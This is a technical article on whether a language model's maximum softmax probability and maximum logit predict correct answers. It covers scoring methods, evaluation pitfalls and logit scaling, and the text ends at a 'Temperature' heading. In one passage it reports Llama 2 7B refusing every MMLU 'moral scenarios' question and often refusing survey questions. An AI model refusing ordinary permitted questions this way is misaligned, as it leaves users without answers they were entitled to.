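# Maximum softmax probability and maximum logit as predictors of correct answers in large language models

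## What are the maximum softmax probability and the maximum logit?

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) and the maximum logit (Max Logit) measure, on different scales, how strongly a language model favours the answer it gives. Researchers use them as confidence scores, to rank answers from least to most likely to be correct. They take almost no extra computation, because the model already computes both as it generates each word.

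Language models sometimes give false answers that read like true ones. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness on Multiple-Choice*, recall a case in which a system built on a language model invented a series of court cases, and two lawyers received formal sanctions. If some number inside the model tends to drop when the model is about to be wrong, a system could monitor that number and decline to answer when it is low. Other researchers have trained models on labelled examples to recognise questions beyond their knowledge, but that costs money and may interfere with the model's other abilities. Plaut and colleagues wanted to know whether the model already contains this information without extra training.

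### From tokens to probabilities

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It has a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands of tokens or more, and its basic operation is to predict the next token. *Transformers* (Wollowski, 2024), a set of lecture slides, uses the phrase "Thanks for all the". Given those words, a model assigns some probability to "fish" and to every other token in its vocabulary. To write a longer passage, the model adds one token to the text and then predicts again from the lengthened text.

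The probabilities appear only at the last step. Before that, the network computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary: a raw number with no upper or lower bound. Write $V$ for the vocabulary, $x$ for the text so far and $L(y; x)$ for the logit of token $y$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(L(y; x))}{\sum_{z \in V} \exp(L(z; x))}$$

Exponentiating makes every number positive, and dividing by the sum makes them add up to one. The exponential also turns differences between logits into ratios between probabilities. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another token's gets about 2.7 times its probability, and a token whose logit is 5 higher gets about 148 times as much.

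Something still has to pick a token. One option is to draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. Greedy decoding, which Plaut and colleagues used, always takes the most probable token instead. (It does this one step at a time and never looks ahead, so the resulting sentence need not be the most probable sentence overall. For an answer that consists of a single letter this hardly matters.)

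The two scores are then simply the largest values before and after the softmax:

$$\text{Max Logit} = \max_{y \in V} L(y; x), \qquad \text{MSP} = \max_{y \in V} P(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is all the text before the model states its answer. Softmax preserves order, so the token with the largest logit also has the largest probability. The two scores can still rank two questions differently by confidence, because the MSP depends on all the logits, while the Max Logit depends only on the largest one.

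### One question, worked through

Plaut and colleagues show a sample question about how nitrogen can pass directly from the atmosphere to the lithosphere (the Earth's rocky outer layer). The options are (A) lightning, (B) cellular respiration, (C) air pollution, and (D) condensation. The prompt asks for only the letter and a period. Suppose a model given this prompt has the logits below for its first token. The logits are invented, but a real model does the same arithmetic.

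| Next token | Logit | exp(logit − 21) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | 1.000 | 0.80 |
| B | 18 | 0.050 | 0.04 |
| C | 19 | 0.135 | 0.11 |
| D | 17 | 0.018 | 0.01 |
| all other tokens together | | 0.050 | 0.04 |

Subtracting 21 from every logit keeps the numbers readable and doesn't change the probabilities, because the same factor cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction. The third column sums to 1.253, so the MSP is 1 divided by 1.253, or 0.80. The Max Logit is 21, and the model's answer, A, is correct.

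Suppose that on a different question the same model gives the four letters logits of 19, 18.5, 18 and 17, with the rest of the vocabulary again adding 0.05 in the rescaled column. Greedy decoding still outputs a letter, which looks as certain as the first one, but the Max Logit has fallen to 19 and the MSP to 0.40.

Plaut and colleagues test the hypothesis that answers of this second kind are wrong more often. The hypothesis concerns tendencies over many questions, so a few confident mistakes would not refute it. In its simplest form, it yields a rule that predicts an answer is correct if its score exceeds an adjustable threshold, and wrong otherwise. Using a confidence score this way is called correctness prediction.

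### Why multiple choice

Plaut and colleagues give two reasons for testing language models on multiple-choice questions with four options, even though most of what people ask these models doesn't take that form.

Each multiple-choice question has exactly one correct answer, so nobody has to judge whether a reply is partly right or whether different wording means the same as the official answer. Multiple choice also makes a low probability easier to interpret. A model asked in open text for the capital of France may split its probability between starting with "Paris", "The" and "It", all of which lead to a correct reply. The top probability is then low even though the model reliably answers correctly, but it would also be low if the model had no good answer. Plaut and colleagues distinguish between these two cases, and multiple choice removes most of the ambiguity by allowing only one correct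 answer.

The format also puts the answer in a single token, such as the "A" in "A.", so only that token's MSP and maximum logit matter. A free reply of thirty tokens has thirty of each, with no obvious way to combine them into a single score.

This setup is less realistic, and Plaut and colleagues warn readers not to assume that the method works equally well on real users' queries.

### Ranking answers and stating probabilities

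An MSP of 0.80 can be read as an 80% chance that the answer is right only if the model is well calibrated. In a well-calibrated model, answers with an MSP of 0.80 are right 80% of the time, and the same match holds at every other value. Predicting correctness doesn't require calibration, only that right answers score higher than wrong ones.

Plaut and colleagues use a hypothetical model to show that calibration differs from the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The model's MSP is 0.9 on every question it gets right and 0.8 on every question it gets wrong, so a threshold of 0.85 separates its right and wrong answers perfectly. But the model is very poorly calibrated. Its MSP is too low by 0.1 on the answers at 0.9, which are always right, and too high by 0.8 on the answers at 0.8, which are always wrong. If the model gets half its questions right, its calibration error (the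 average gap between MSP and actual success rate, over groups of answers with similar MSPs) is 0.45.

A perfectly calibrated score can also be useless for finding mistakes. If a model is right on 70% of questions and gives every answer a score of 0.7, the score matches its accuracy but is the same for right and wrong answers.

Both examples work because correctness prediction depends only on how the scores rank the answers. Squaring or halving every probability changes the calibration but keeps the ranking. The usual measure of correctness prediction, AUROC, is the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one, so it also depends only on the ranking. The Max Logit can therefore compete with the maximum softmax probability even though, as Plaut and colleagues note, it has no calibration, since a logit of 21 is not a probability.

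Calibration would still be useful. With a well-calibrated model, a user who can tolerate errors on 5% of the answers given could have the model answer only when its MSP exceeds 0.95, and the error rate would stay within that limit without anyone checking answers. If the score only ranks answers by how likely they are to be correct, someone has to grade a sample of them first to choose the threshold.

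### Where the idea came from

Refusing the cases with a low top probability is a much older idea than the language model. Chow (1957) treated machine reading of printed characters as a statistical decision, with separate weights for errors, rejections and correct recognitions. The rule that now bears his name comes from his later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). In the notation of Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, a system should reject an input $x$ whenever

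$$\max_k P(\omega_k \mid x) < T$$

where $\omega_1, \omega_2, \ldots$ are the possible classes and $T$ is a threshold. Replace "classes" with "tokens" and the left-hand side is the MSP.

If the top class has probability $p$, choosing it is wrong with probability $1 - p$, so the expected loss from answering is $1 - p$ times the loss from an error. The loss from rejecting is fixed. Rejection is therefore better when $1 - p$ is greater than the loss from a rejection divided by the loss from an error. *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers* (Dalitz, 2009) derives this threshold from Chow's work. For example, if the loss from handing a case to a human is a fifth of the loss from an error, the classifier should reject every case with $p$ below 0.8. Chow also proved that the rule is optimal, meaning that it rejects as few cases as possible for a given error rate. *A Connection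 Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) still treats it as the optimal rule, for models that pass logits through a softmax.

The proof assumes that the probabilities are exactly known, and they never are. Fumera and colleagues showed what can go wrong with a two-class example in which the estimates run too high for one class and too low for the other, in the region where the two overlap. No single threshold then picks out the right cases to reject. They proposed a separate threshold for each class, and on images of English farmland this gave higher accuracy than Chow's rule at the same rejection rates. (That comparison is weaker than it looks, since they tuned the thresholds on the same test pixels that they reported results for, which favours the rule with five adjustable numbers over the rule with one. The two-class example doesn't depend on it.)

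Chow's rule can work without calibrated probabilities. Dalitz points out that it needs only a quantity that rises and falls with the true probability, because one can adjust the threshold to match. Estimates that are uniformly too high don't change the ranking. The problem in the two-class example was that the estimates put cases in the wrong order.

Chow's rule is also limited to ambiguous inputs, because it assumes that every class is known in advance. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish rejecting an input because it is ambiguous from rejecting it because it resembles nothing in the training data. This limit matters for any score built on a softmax, because a softmax divides a total probability of one among the known classes even when the input is nonsense.

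Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, studied both that problem and error detection. They proposed the MSP as a simple baseline for both, which more complex methods should outperform. For error detection, they trained ordinary classifiers and measured how well the MSP separated the test examples each classifier got right from those it got wrong. All figures in the table are percentages, and an AUROC of 50 is chance level.

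| Task | Test examples misclassified | AUROC of the MSP | Mean MSP on the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.7 | 97 | 86 |
| Small photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 5.0 | 93 | 80 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 20.7 | 87 | 66 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative (IMDB) | 11.9 | 82 | 74 |
| Newsgroup posts, 15 subjects | 7.3 | 89 | 53 |
| Reuters news, 6 subjects | 2.5 | 89 | 77 |
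| Reuters news, 40 subjects | 7.6 | 91 | 62 |
| Parts of speech, *Wall Street Journal* | 3.7 | 96 | 71 |
| Parts of speech, tweets | 12.6 | 89 | 69 |

The last two columns show that the digit classifier gave its wrong answers a probability of 86% on average, but still had an AUROC of 97%. Anyone who took those probabilities at face value would have trusted the wrong answers, but the AUROC was high because correct answers usually scored even higher. This real classifier behaved similarly to the model with 0.9 and 0.8.

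Hendrycks and Gimpel were blunt about the face-value reading. They fed random noise to a digit classifier, and it assigned its chosen digit a probability of 91% on average. They put the blame on the exponential, which grows so fast that a small lead in the logits becomes a large lead in probability. The prediction probability "viewed in isolation can be misleading", they wrote, even though comparing it across examples works well. (They tested speech recognition too, but only for detecting unfamiliar audio, because a transcript can be wrong by degrees and doesn't divide neatly into right and wrong.)

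The maximum logit came into use after the MSP. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) lists both among the scores for recognising inputs unlike the training data.

The networks in the table were small and specialised, some only about one layer deep, and none of them answered questions in words. We therefore can't infer from an AUROC of 97% on handwritten digits how well the MSP will predict a chat model's correct answers on a science exam. A classifier also computes one softmax per input, and so has one MSP, whereas a language model computes a new softmax for every token it writes, so anyone using the MSP has to decide which token contains the answer.

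## How are the two scores read from a multiple-choice answer?

A chat model may answer a multiple-choice question with two tokens, a letter and a period, or with several sentences, so researchers need a rule for picking the token that contains the answer.

### Searching the written reply

Plaut and colleagues tried two wordings of their request for a letter and a period, without worked examples in the prompt. Their procedure then has four steps:

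1. The model writes its reply by greedy decoding.
2. A program looks for the first "A.", "B." and so on in the reply, and records the MSP and the Max Logit at the position of the capital letter.
3. If no letter with a period turns up, the program looks for a bare letter.
4. If that fails too, the program records both scores as zero and marks the answer wrong.

The same search determines which option the model chose, so the score and the grade always belong to the same letter. This also depends on greedy decoding. If the model sampled its tokens at random, it could write "B" where "A" was the most probable token, and the MSP would then be the probability of "A" rather than "B".

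Most replies followed the format. A letter and a period appeared at the start of 87% of replies and somewhere in 92%. Excluding the weaker models (Falcon, Llama 2, Mistral and Yi 6B) raises those figures to 93% and 97%. Only 0.4% of all replies were unparseable, meaning both searches failed.

In the reply "A possible answer could be C.", a search for a letter followed by a period skips the article "A" and finds the "C". If the model leaves off the final period, the program looks for a letter without a period and picks the article "A" instead. Plaut and colleagues describe no safeguard against this error, which could affect at most the about 8% of replies that had no letter with a period.

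Scoring failures as zero is less innocent than it looks. No real MSP is zero, so an unparseable reply ranks below all the others, and it also counts as wrong. Each one therefore pushes the AUROC up. Suppose a score is worthless on ordinary replies, with an AUROC of 50%, and a fifth of the model's wrong answers are unparseable. A random wrong answer then has a 20% chance of losing to every correct answer and an 80% chance of being a coin flip, so the AUROC is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. (For the Max Logit, zero isn't a natural minimum, because logits can be negative.)

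The inflation is small on average because only 0.4% of replies are affected, but Plaut and colleagues found one serious case. Many of Falcon 7B's first replies consisted of a lone period or an end-of-text token, which made its wrong answers very easy to detect. They fixed this by deleting the newline at the end of the prompt, and reported that they made this change only for Falcon 7B.

### Multiplying over the whole reply

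One can multiply the MSPs of all the tokens in the reply instead of using the MSP of one token. Under greedy decoding, this product is the probability the model assigns to the whole reply.

The product falls as the answer gets longer, even if the letter's probability stays the same. If the letter has a probability of 0.80 and the period 0.99, the product is 0.79. If the model adds a twenty-token explanation with a probability of 0.9 per token, the product drops below 0.10.

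Plaut and colleagues repeated their analysis with the product to check that their findings didn't depend on the choice of token. Across their 15 models, the correlation between a model's accuracy and its AUROC was r = 0.83 with the product and 0.81 with the answer token alone. With the product, the probabilities were no longer consistently too high, and some were too low, possibly because some replies included explanations.

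This is good evidence that the pattern across models holds with either method, but weaker evidence that the two methods agree on individual answers, since a correlation over 15 averages can stay the same while many answers change rank. Most of the replies were also so short that the product had little chance to differ. The researchers didn't multiply the maximum logits, because the result wouldn't be a probability.

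### Raw and normalised letter probabilities

Many evaluations run the model only once per question instead of having it write a reply. They look at the probabilities for the first token of the reply and take the most probable option letter as the answer. The evaluator must still decide how to treat the probability assigned to tokens that aren't option letters.

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, define the two common answers. Let $\ell^*$ be the predicted letter and $\mathcal{L}$ the set of valid letters. The raw and the normalised confidence are

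$$\hat{p}_{\text{raw}} = P(\ell^*), \qquad \hat{p}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{P(\ell^*)}{\sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} P(\ell)}$$

The raw version equals the MSP whenever a letter is the most probable token. The normalised version rescales the letters' probabilities so that they sum to one, which is why people call it label-set normalisation.

The choice can reverse the order of two questions, as in this invented example:

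| | A | B | C | D | Other tokens | Raw score of A | Normalised score of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Question 2 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

On question 1 the probabilities of the answer letters add up to 0.80, so the normalised score is 0.60 divided by 0.80, or 0.75. On question 2 they add up to 1, so normalising doesn't change the score. The model is slightly more confident on question 2 by the raw score, but clearly more confident on question 1 by the normalised score. Normalising therefore puts the two questions in the correct order if the model is right on question 1 and wrong on question 2, and in the wrong order if the reverse is true.

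Normalising makes sense if the missing 0.20 belongs to "The", as the start of "The answer is A", because that probability has nothing to do with doubt. If it belongs to the start of "None of these", it is a sign of doubt, and normalising discards it.

Normalising never changes which letter has the highest probability on a given question. If the letters' total probability is the same on every question, normalising divides every score by the same number, so the ranking of the questions doesn't change either. The calibration error would still change, perhaps by a lot.

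Karmakar and Chatterjee measured the effect on calibration in five small instruction-tuned models (3 to 8 billion parameters), using five datasets with five prompt variants each and 500 examples for each of the 125 combinations. The calibration error differed between raw and normalised probabilities by 0.149 on average, and by more than 0.20 in 24% of the combinations. The largest difference occurred when Mistral 7B classified film reviews under a prompt with a changed output format, where the error was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with normalised ones. The average shift was largest for prompts with three worked examples (0.247) and smallest for prompts that put the instruction before the question (0.085).

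They recommend the normalised form, mainly because it allows comparisons between papers and between tasks with different numbers of options. Their argument is about calibration, and they didn't measure AUROC, so we can't infer from the 0.149 how often normalising reorders right and wrong answers.

A more serious weakness of normalisation is that it returns a number even when the model gives the permitted answers almost no probability. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote a prompt asking how many of 100 readers, given only a short note, would answer a multiple-choice question correctly. The prompt quoted the question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and allowed the replies 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In one case Qwen3-4B, a small open model, gave "A" a probability of almost exactly 1, because it was about to answer the quoted question first.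 The five permitted numbers together had a probability of about 0.000000000005, yet dividing each number's probability by that total still produces a plausible-looking forecast.

Across three Qwen3 models, these forecasts separated the questions the reader got right from the others with an AUROC of 49.3%, no better than chance. When Guo and colleagues began the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the AUROC rose to 61.5%.

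A normalised score can still rank answers well when its options hold almost no probability. Guo and colleagues tested a method in which the prompt shows the model a proposed answer and asks whether it is true. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions from 57 subjects, "True" and "False" again held almost none of the probability, and the raw probability of "True" had an AUROC of 50.3%. Normalising "True" against "False" at the same position raised the AUROC to 66.0%. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it rose from 47.3% to 86.0%. A low total for the options is a good reason to look at what the model actually writes, but only grading a sample of answers will show whether the score works.

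### When the first token isn't the answer

The single-step method assumes that the model begins its reply with its answer, but chat models often begin with "Sure" or a refusal. The evaluator then picks the most probable letter at a position where the model would not have written one, and this letter may differ from the one in the finished reply.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, counted how often that happens. They gave six chat models MMLU questions and told them to answer with only a single letter. For each question, they compared the most probable letter at the first position with the option chosen in the written text, which a trained classifier identified. All figures are percentages.

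| Model | Answers that differ | Accuracy of written answer | Accuracy of first-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0 | 66.3 | 65.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1 | 52.0 | 51.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2 | 55.6 | 53.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3 | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4 | 41.0 | 34.9 |

Comparing accuracies misses much of the disagreement. Mistral 7B v0.1 gave different answers on 15.1% of the questions, but the two accuracies are less than a percentage point apart because the gains and losses nearly cancel. The disagreement still affects confidence scores, because on those questions the score is for a different answer from the one the user reads.

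On survey questions about public issues, where refusals are common, the mismatch between first-token and written answers reached 66.2% for Llama 2 7B. The same model also refused every MMLU question in the "moral scenarios" subject. The prompt also caused mismatches. When Wang and colleagues included a sample question with the line "Answer: C", the first-token method chose C about 85% of the time for Llama 2 70B, although the written answers were spread more evenly.

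*Look at the Text* (2024), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, found that written answers were also more robust to changes in the prompts. The two methods were about equally robust where they agreed, as they mostly did for one Mistral model.

Newer models have the same problem. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) measured how often the most probable first token was a valid answer letter. On MMLU, the rate was 85.9% for Qwen 2 7B, 27.6% for Mistral Nemo 12B, 10.7% for Phi-4 and 9.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. They call it "misalignment" when the first token is not a valid letter, and "misinterpretation" when it is a valid letter but not used as the answer, like the article in "A possible answer could be C".

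Their remedy is to begin the model's reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and let the model continue from there. For Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the share of valid first tokens from 9.5% to 99.3%, and the model's calibration error on MMLU fell from 0.206 to 0.129. The remedy doesn't always work this well, since Phi-4 reached only 41.2% valid first tokens.

Picking the most probable letter gave Llama 3.1 8B an accuracy of 68.4% on MMLU with the added opening and 63.1% without it. Without the opening, the model's next token would almost never have been a letter, but the letter probabilities still contained most of the model's information about the question.

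When a prompt asks for written reasoning, the first position in the reply is useless for reading the answer. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that scoring the first character of such replies cut the apparent accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, by 72 to 88%. Searching the same replies for phrases like "Final answer: B" recovered nearly all the loss.

Plaut and colleagues' rule avoids most of this because it takes the score from the letter the model actually wrote. But that score is conditional on the words before the letter. In the reply "The answer is B.", the MSP at "B" is the probability of "B" given that the model has already written "The answer is".

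### One letter, several tokens

A letter can correspond to more than one token in the vocabulary. In Llama 3.1, "D" is token 35, and "D" with a space before it is token 423. Each has its own logit and probability.

If a prompt ends in "Answer:", the evaluator can add a space to the prompt and read the probability of "D", or leave the space out and read the probability of " D". Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, report that published studies and standard evaluation software are split between the two. They tried both on 15 models. Reading the letter together with its space gave higher accuracy on MMLU for every model, usually by less than 3 percentage points. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the best continuation of a short text, Qwen 2.5 72B gained more than 11 points. The change also swapped the top two models on MMLU. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Qwen 2.5 72B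 by 82.3% to 81.9% with the bare letter, but trailed it by 82.6% to 83.2% with the spaced one.

The confidence scores also changed. With normalised probabilities, the calibration error of Gemma 3 4B fell from 7.4% to 1.7%, while that of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct rose slightly, from 3.9% to 4.9%. The effect vanished when the options were labelled with numbers, because the tokeniser always splits " 1" into a space and a "1", so both methods read the same final token.

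Raw scores also count only one version of a letter when both are likely at the same position. If a model gives "A" a probability of 0.50 and " A" a probability of 0.30, it has put 0.80 on the same answer, but its MSP is 0.50. The Max Logit likewise reflects only the larger of the two logits.

Guo and colleagues found cases where the first token can't distinguish the options. In one test, they put a space in front of each of five numerical ratings. The ratings' share of the probability on Qwen3-4B rose from almost nothing to 99.4%, but all five now began with the same token, the space, so they had the same first-token score. Guo and colleagues recommend converting each option to tokens as a continuation of the prompt and checking that the first tokens differ. They also recommend checking how the prompt ends. Two of their models, Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B, often produced a space or a newline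 first because the prompt didn't end with one.

### What commercial interfaces return

Anyone who runs an open model can read every logit. Users of a commercial model see only what the provider's interface returns, which is at best a list of log-probabilities for the most likely tokens. A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so −0.22 means a probability of about 0.80.

For GPT-4o, OpenAI returned the 20 most likely tokens at each position. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning about fables, used this list and consistently found the option letters in it. The list is enough for the raw score, and normally for the normalised one too, since a missing letter can't be more likely than the least likely token listed.

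Plaut and colleagues couldn't test OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, reasoning models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer, because the interface gave neither logits nor probabilities for them. OpenAI has kept this restriction in the GPT-5 series. Users in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quote the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", though they did get log-probabilities from GPT-5.1. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 accept requests for log-probabilities only with reasoning switched off. A user in another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reports that GPT-5.1 returned an empty list when the request also forced the reply into a fixed data format, which is an obvious way to make a model answer with just a letter. These are users' tests of particular versions, and OpenAI's later models may behave differently.

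Anthropic offers an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's interface. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* states that it silently ignores most settings it doesn't support, and the mid-2026 documentation lists the log-probability field of the response as always empty. A program written for OpenAI's models would therefore run without an error message but get no scores. Google has a similar compatible interface for its Gemini models. A reply from 2025 or earlier on its developer forum, in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, states that log-probabilities don't work in the compatible interface yet. The reply doesn't cover Google's own Gemini interface.

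None of these lists can yield the maximum logit. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

$$\log P(y \mid x) = L(y; x) - \log \sum_{z \in V} \exp(L(z; x))$$

The interface returns the left-hand side. The user doesn't know the last term, the log-sum-exp, which is the same for every token at a given position. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a Max Logit of 21 and a Max Logit of 31 can correspond to identical probabilities.

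Subtracting one token's log-probability from another's gives the difference between their logits, because the unknown term cancels. But these differences don't determine the logits themselves, even if we have the log-probability of every token in the vocabulary. Plaut and colleagues could therefore compute the Max Logit for their 13 open models but not for GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o.

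## When do the two scores rank answers differently?

The logarithm of the softmax formula, applied to the top token, shows exactly when the two scores rank questions differently:

$$\log \text{MSP} = \text{Max Logit} - \log \sum_{z \in V} \exp(L(z; x))$$

The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the maximum logit minus the log-sum-exp of all the logits. Taking a logarithm doesn't change a ranking, so if the log-sum-exp were the same on every question, the two scores would rank all answers identically. They rank two answers in opposite orders when one has the larger maximum logit but its log-sum-exp is larger by even more.

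Take two questions where only the four letters matter, with these invented logits:

| | Logits | Max Logit | Log-sum-exp | Log MSP | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near tie | 20, 19, 19, 19 | 20 | 20.74 | −0.74 | 0.48 |
| Clear win | 14, 8, 8, 8 | 14 | 14.01 | −0.01 | 0.99 |

By Max Logit the near tie is the safer answer, and by MSP the clear win is. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the top token's exponential shows why. If $g_i$ is the gap between the top logit and the logit of rival token $i$, then

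$$\text{MSP} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_i \exp(-g_i)}$$

The MSP depends only on the gaps, and the Max Logit depends only on how high the top logit is.

The two scores should often rank answers differently, because the log MSP varies so little. It rises by only 0.92 as the MSP goes from 0.4 to 1. If a model's Max Logit varies by 5 or 10 from question to question while its MSP stays in that range, nearly all of the variation comes from the log-sum-exp.

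### Adding a constant to every logit

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so it doesn't change a language model's usual training loss. That loss, cross-entropy, is minus the log-probability of the actual next token.

Training therefore doesn't directly favor any overall level of the logits. Kim (2026) shows this in *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* with the gradient, which the training algorithm uses to set the direction of each update. The gradient for each logit is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is correct. The probabilities sum to 1, so the gradients sum to zero and don't push the overall level up or down.

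The average level of the logits varies between questions, which can affect how the maximum logit ranks answers. A model computes each logit as the dot product of a fixed vector for the token (its output embedding) and a vector that summarises the text so far (the final hidden state, $h$). The mean logit over the vocabulary is therefore $\mu \cdot h$, where $\mu$ is the mean output embedding (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026, *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*). Since $h$ changes with the question, so does the mean logit, unless $\mu$ is zero.

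Subtracting $\mu$ from every output embedding makes the mean logit zero without changing any probabilities. TransformerLens, a software library for studying the insides of language models, does this by default when it processes weights. Its documentation, *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, states that the step "changes the logits but not the log probs". Suppose the near tie has a Max Logit of 20 and a mean logit of 12 over the whole vocabulary, while the clear win has a Max Logit of 14 and a mean of 2. Centring reduces the Max Logits to 8 and 12, so the clear win now ranks first. How someone loaded the model can therefore affect the AUROC of the Max Logit but not that of the MSP, apart from rounding. Plaut and colleagues loaded their open models through Hugging Face's software, and anyone who tries to reproduce their Max Logit results should check that their own software doesn't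 centre the weights.

The softmax discards only the mean logit, which is one number per position. Anyone with the full list of probabilities can still compute the centred Max Logit, because it equals the log MSP minus the average log-probability over the vocabulary. If raw logits contain information about correctness that the probabilities lack, that information must be in the mean logit.

### What holds the logits in place

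The final normalisation layer helps limit the size of a model's logits. The common version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the hidden state's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies learned adjustments, which keeps the length of $h$ roughly fixed. Each logit is a dot product of $h$ and an output embedding, so it can't exceed the product of their lengths. But this limit is loose, since output embeddings can grow during training and all the logits can still rise or fall together.

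*Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) reproduced such a drift in small models at high learning rates. Towards the end of training, the logits diverged and became very negative. Large positive or negative logits can cause errors because computers store large numbers more coarsely. Stollenwerk and colleagues give the example of one logit at 128.5 and ten at 128. The top token's probability should be 0.142, but if the computer rounds its logit to 128, the probability drops to 0.091.

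The most widely used fix is the z-loss, which came from PaLM, an earlier Google language model. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$10^{-4} \cdot \left( \log \sum_{z \in V} \exp(L(z; x)) \right)^2$$

The quantity in the brackets is the log-sum-exp, the term that separates the two scores. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, gives this formula with the same coefficient. If the penalty held the log-sum-exp at exactly zero on every question, the Max Logit would equal the log MSP and the two scores would rank answers identically. In practice the penalty is weak, adding only 0.04 to the loss at a log-sum-exp of 20. It can still lower the overall level over a long training run, because shifting all the logits equally leaves cross-entropy unchanged, but small differences between questions add almost nothing to the loss and may survive. Stollenwerk and colleagues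 briefly mention a variant used in Baichuan 2, another language model, that penalises the square of the maximum logit. This in effect trains the Max Logit towards zero for reasons unrelated to whether answers are correct.

Google's Gemma 2 models limit the logits with a formula instead of a penalty. *Gemma 2* (2024) describes this "soft-capping", which replaces each final logit $L$ by

$$30 \cdot \tanh(L / 30)$$

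so that it always lies between −30 and 30. A more recent small model, described in *Limite 1B* (2026), squeezes its logits between 0 and 23 with a similar curve. The curve always rises, so it doesn't change the order in which the Max Logit ranks questions. It does change the gaps. Logits of 20 and 19 end up 0.67 apart, whereas logits of 40 and 39 end up only 0.25 apart. In a soft-capped model, adding a constant before the cap therefore changes the probabilities, and training does have a reason to prefer one level to another. (Centring the output embeddings is no longer harmless in such a model either.)

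The training algorithm also affects the size of the logits. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) compared several algorithms for the output layer of a one-billion-parameter model without soft-capping, and the widely used AdamW produced substantially larger raw logits. Stollenwerk and colleagues cite earlier work that traces the common shift of the output embeddings to Adam, the algorithm on which AdamW is based. This fits with Kim's gradient. Under plain gradient descent, the updates to the output embeddings cancel, so their mean would stay where it started (if the model doesn't also use them as input embeddings). Adam rescales each weight's update separately, so the updates no longer cancel.

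So a Max Logit of 21 may be high for one model and low for another, depending on the cap, the penalty and the optimiser. The score can still rank a single model's answers, but a threshold chosen for one model can't be used to set the threshold for another.

### Neurons that change the size of the logits

Training also produces parts inside the model that adjust the logits from one text to the next. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied "entropy neurons", which sit in the last layer and change how confident the model is while hardly changing which token it predicts. They work in an indirect way:

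1. The neuron adds a large vector to the hidden state, in a direction that the output embeddings almost ignore.
2. The hidden state gets longer, although the logits have barely changed.
3. The final normalisation layer divides the longer state by a larger number, so everything else in it shrinks.
4. All the logits shrink towards zero by about the same factor, and the gaps between them shrink too.

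To test this in GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues set each neuron to its average value and measured the change in the loss. They then repeated the test with the normalisation layer's divisor held fixed. Holding it fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for the six entropy neurons it removed much of the effect on the loss, in some cases nearly all of it. They found similar neurons in other models, including Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

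The entropy neurons seem to lower the model's confidence in case its prediction is wrong. When the researchers repeated a passage of 100 tokens, GPT-2 Small became very confident about the second copy, since it could predict each token from the first. When they held one entropy neuron down to its earlier average, the model became even more confident, and the entropy of its predictions (a measure of how widely the probability is spread) fell by up to 70%. These experiments used ordinary text, so they don't show how active the neurons are when a chat model answers an exam question.

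Shrinking the logits changes both scores, whereas adding a constant changes only the Max Logit. Halving the logits of the near tie lowers its Max Logit from 20 to 10 and its MSP from 0.48 to 0.35. Both scores fall because the top logit is positive. If the logits were −20, −21, −21 and −21, halving them would lower the MSP by the same amount but raise the Max Logit to −10. This matters for models whose log-sum-exp is near zero, because their top logit is at or below about zero. In such a model, an entropy neuron that reduces confidence could raise the Max Logit.

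### Temperature

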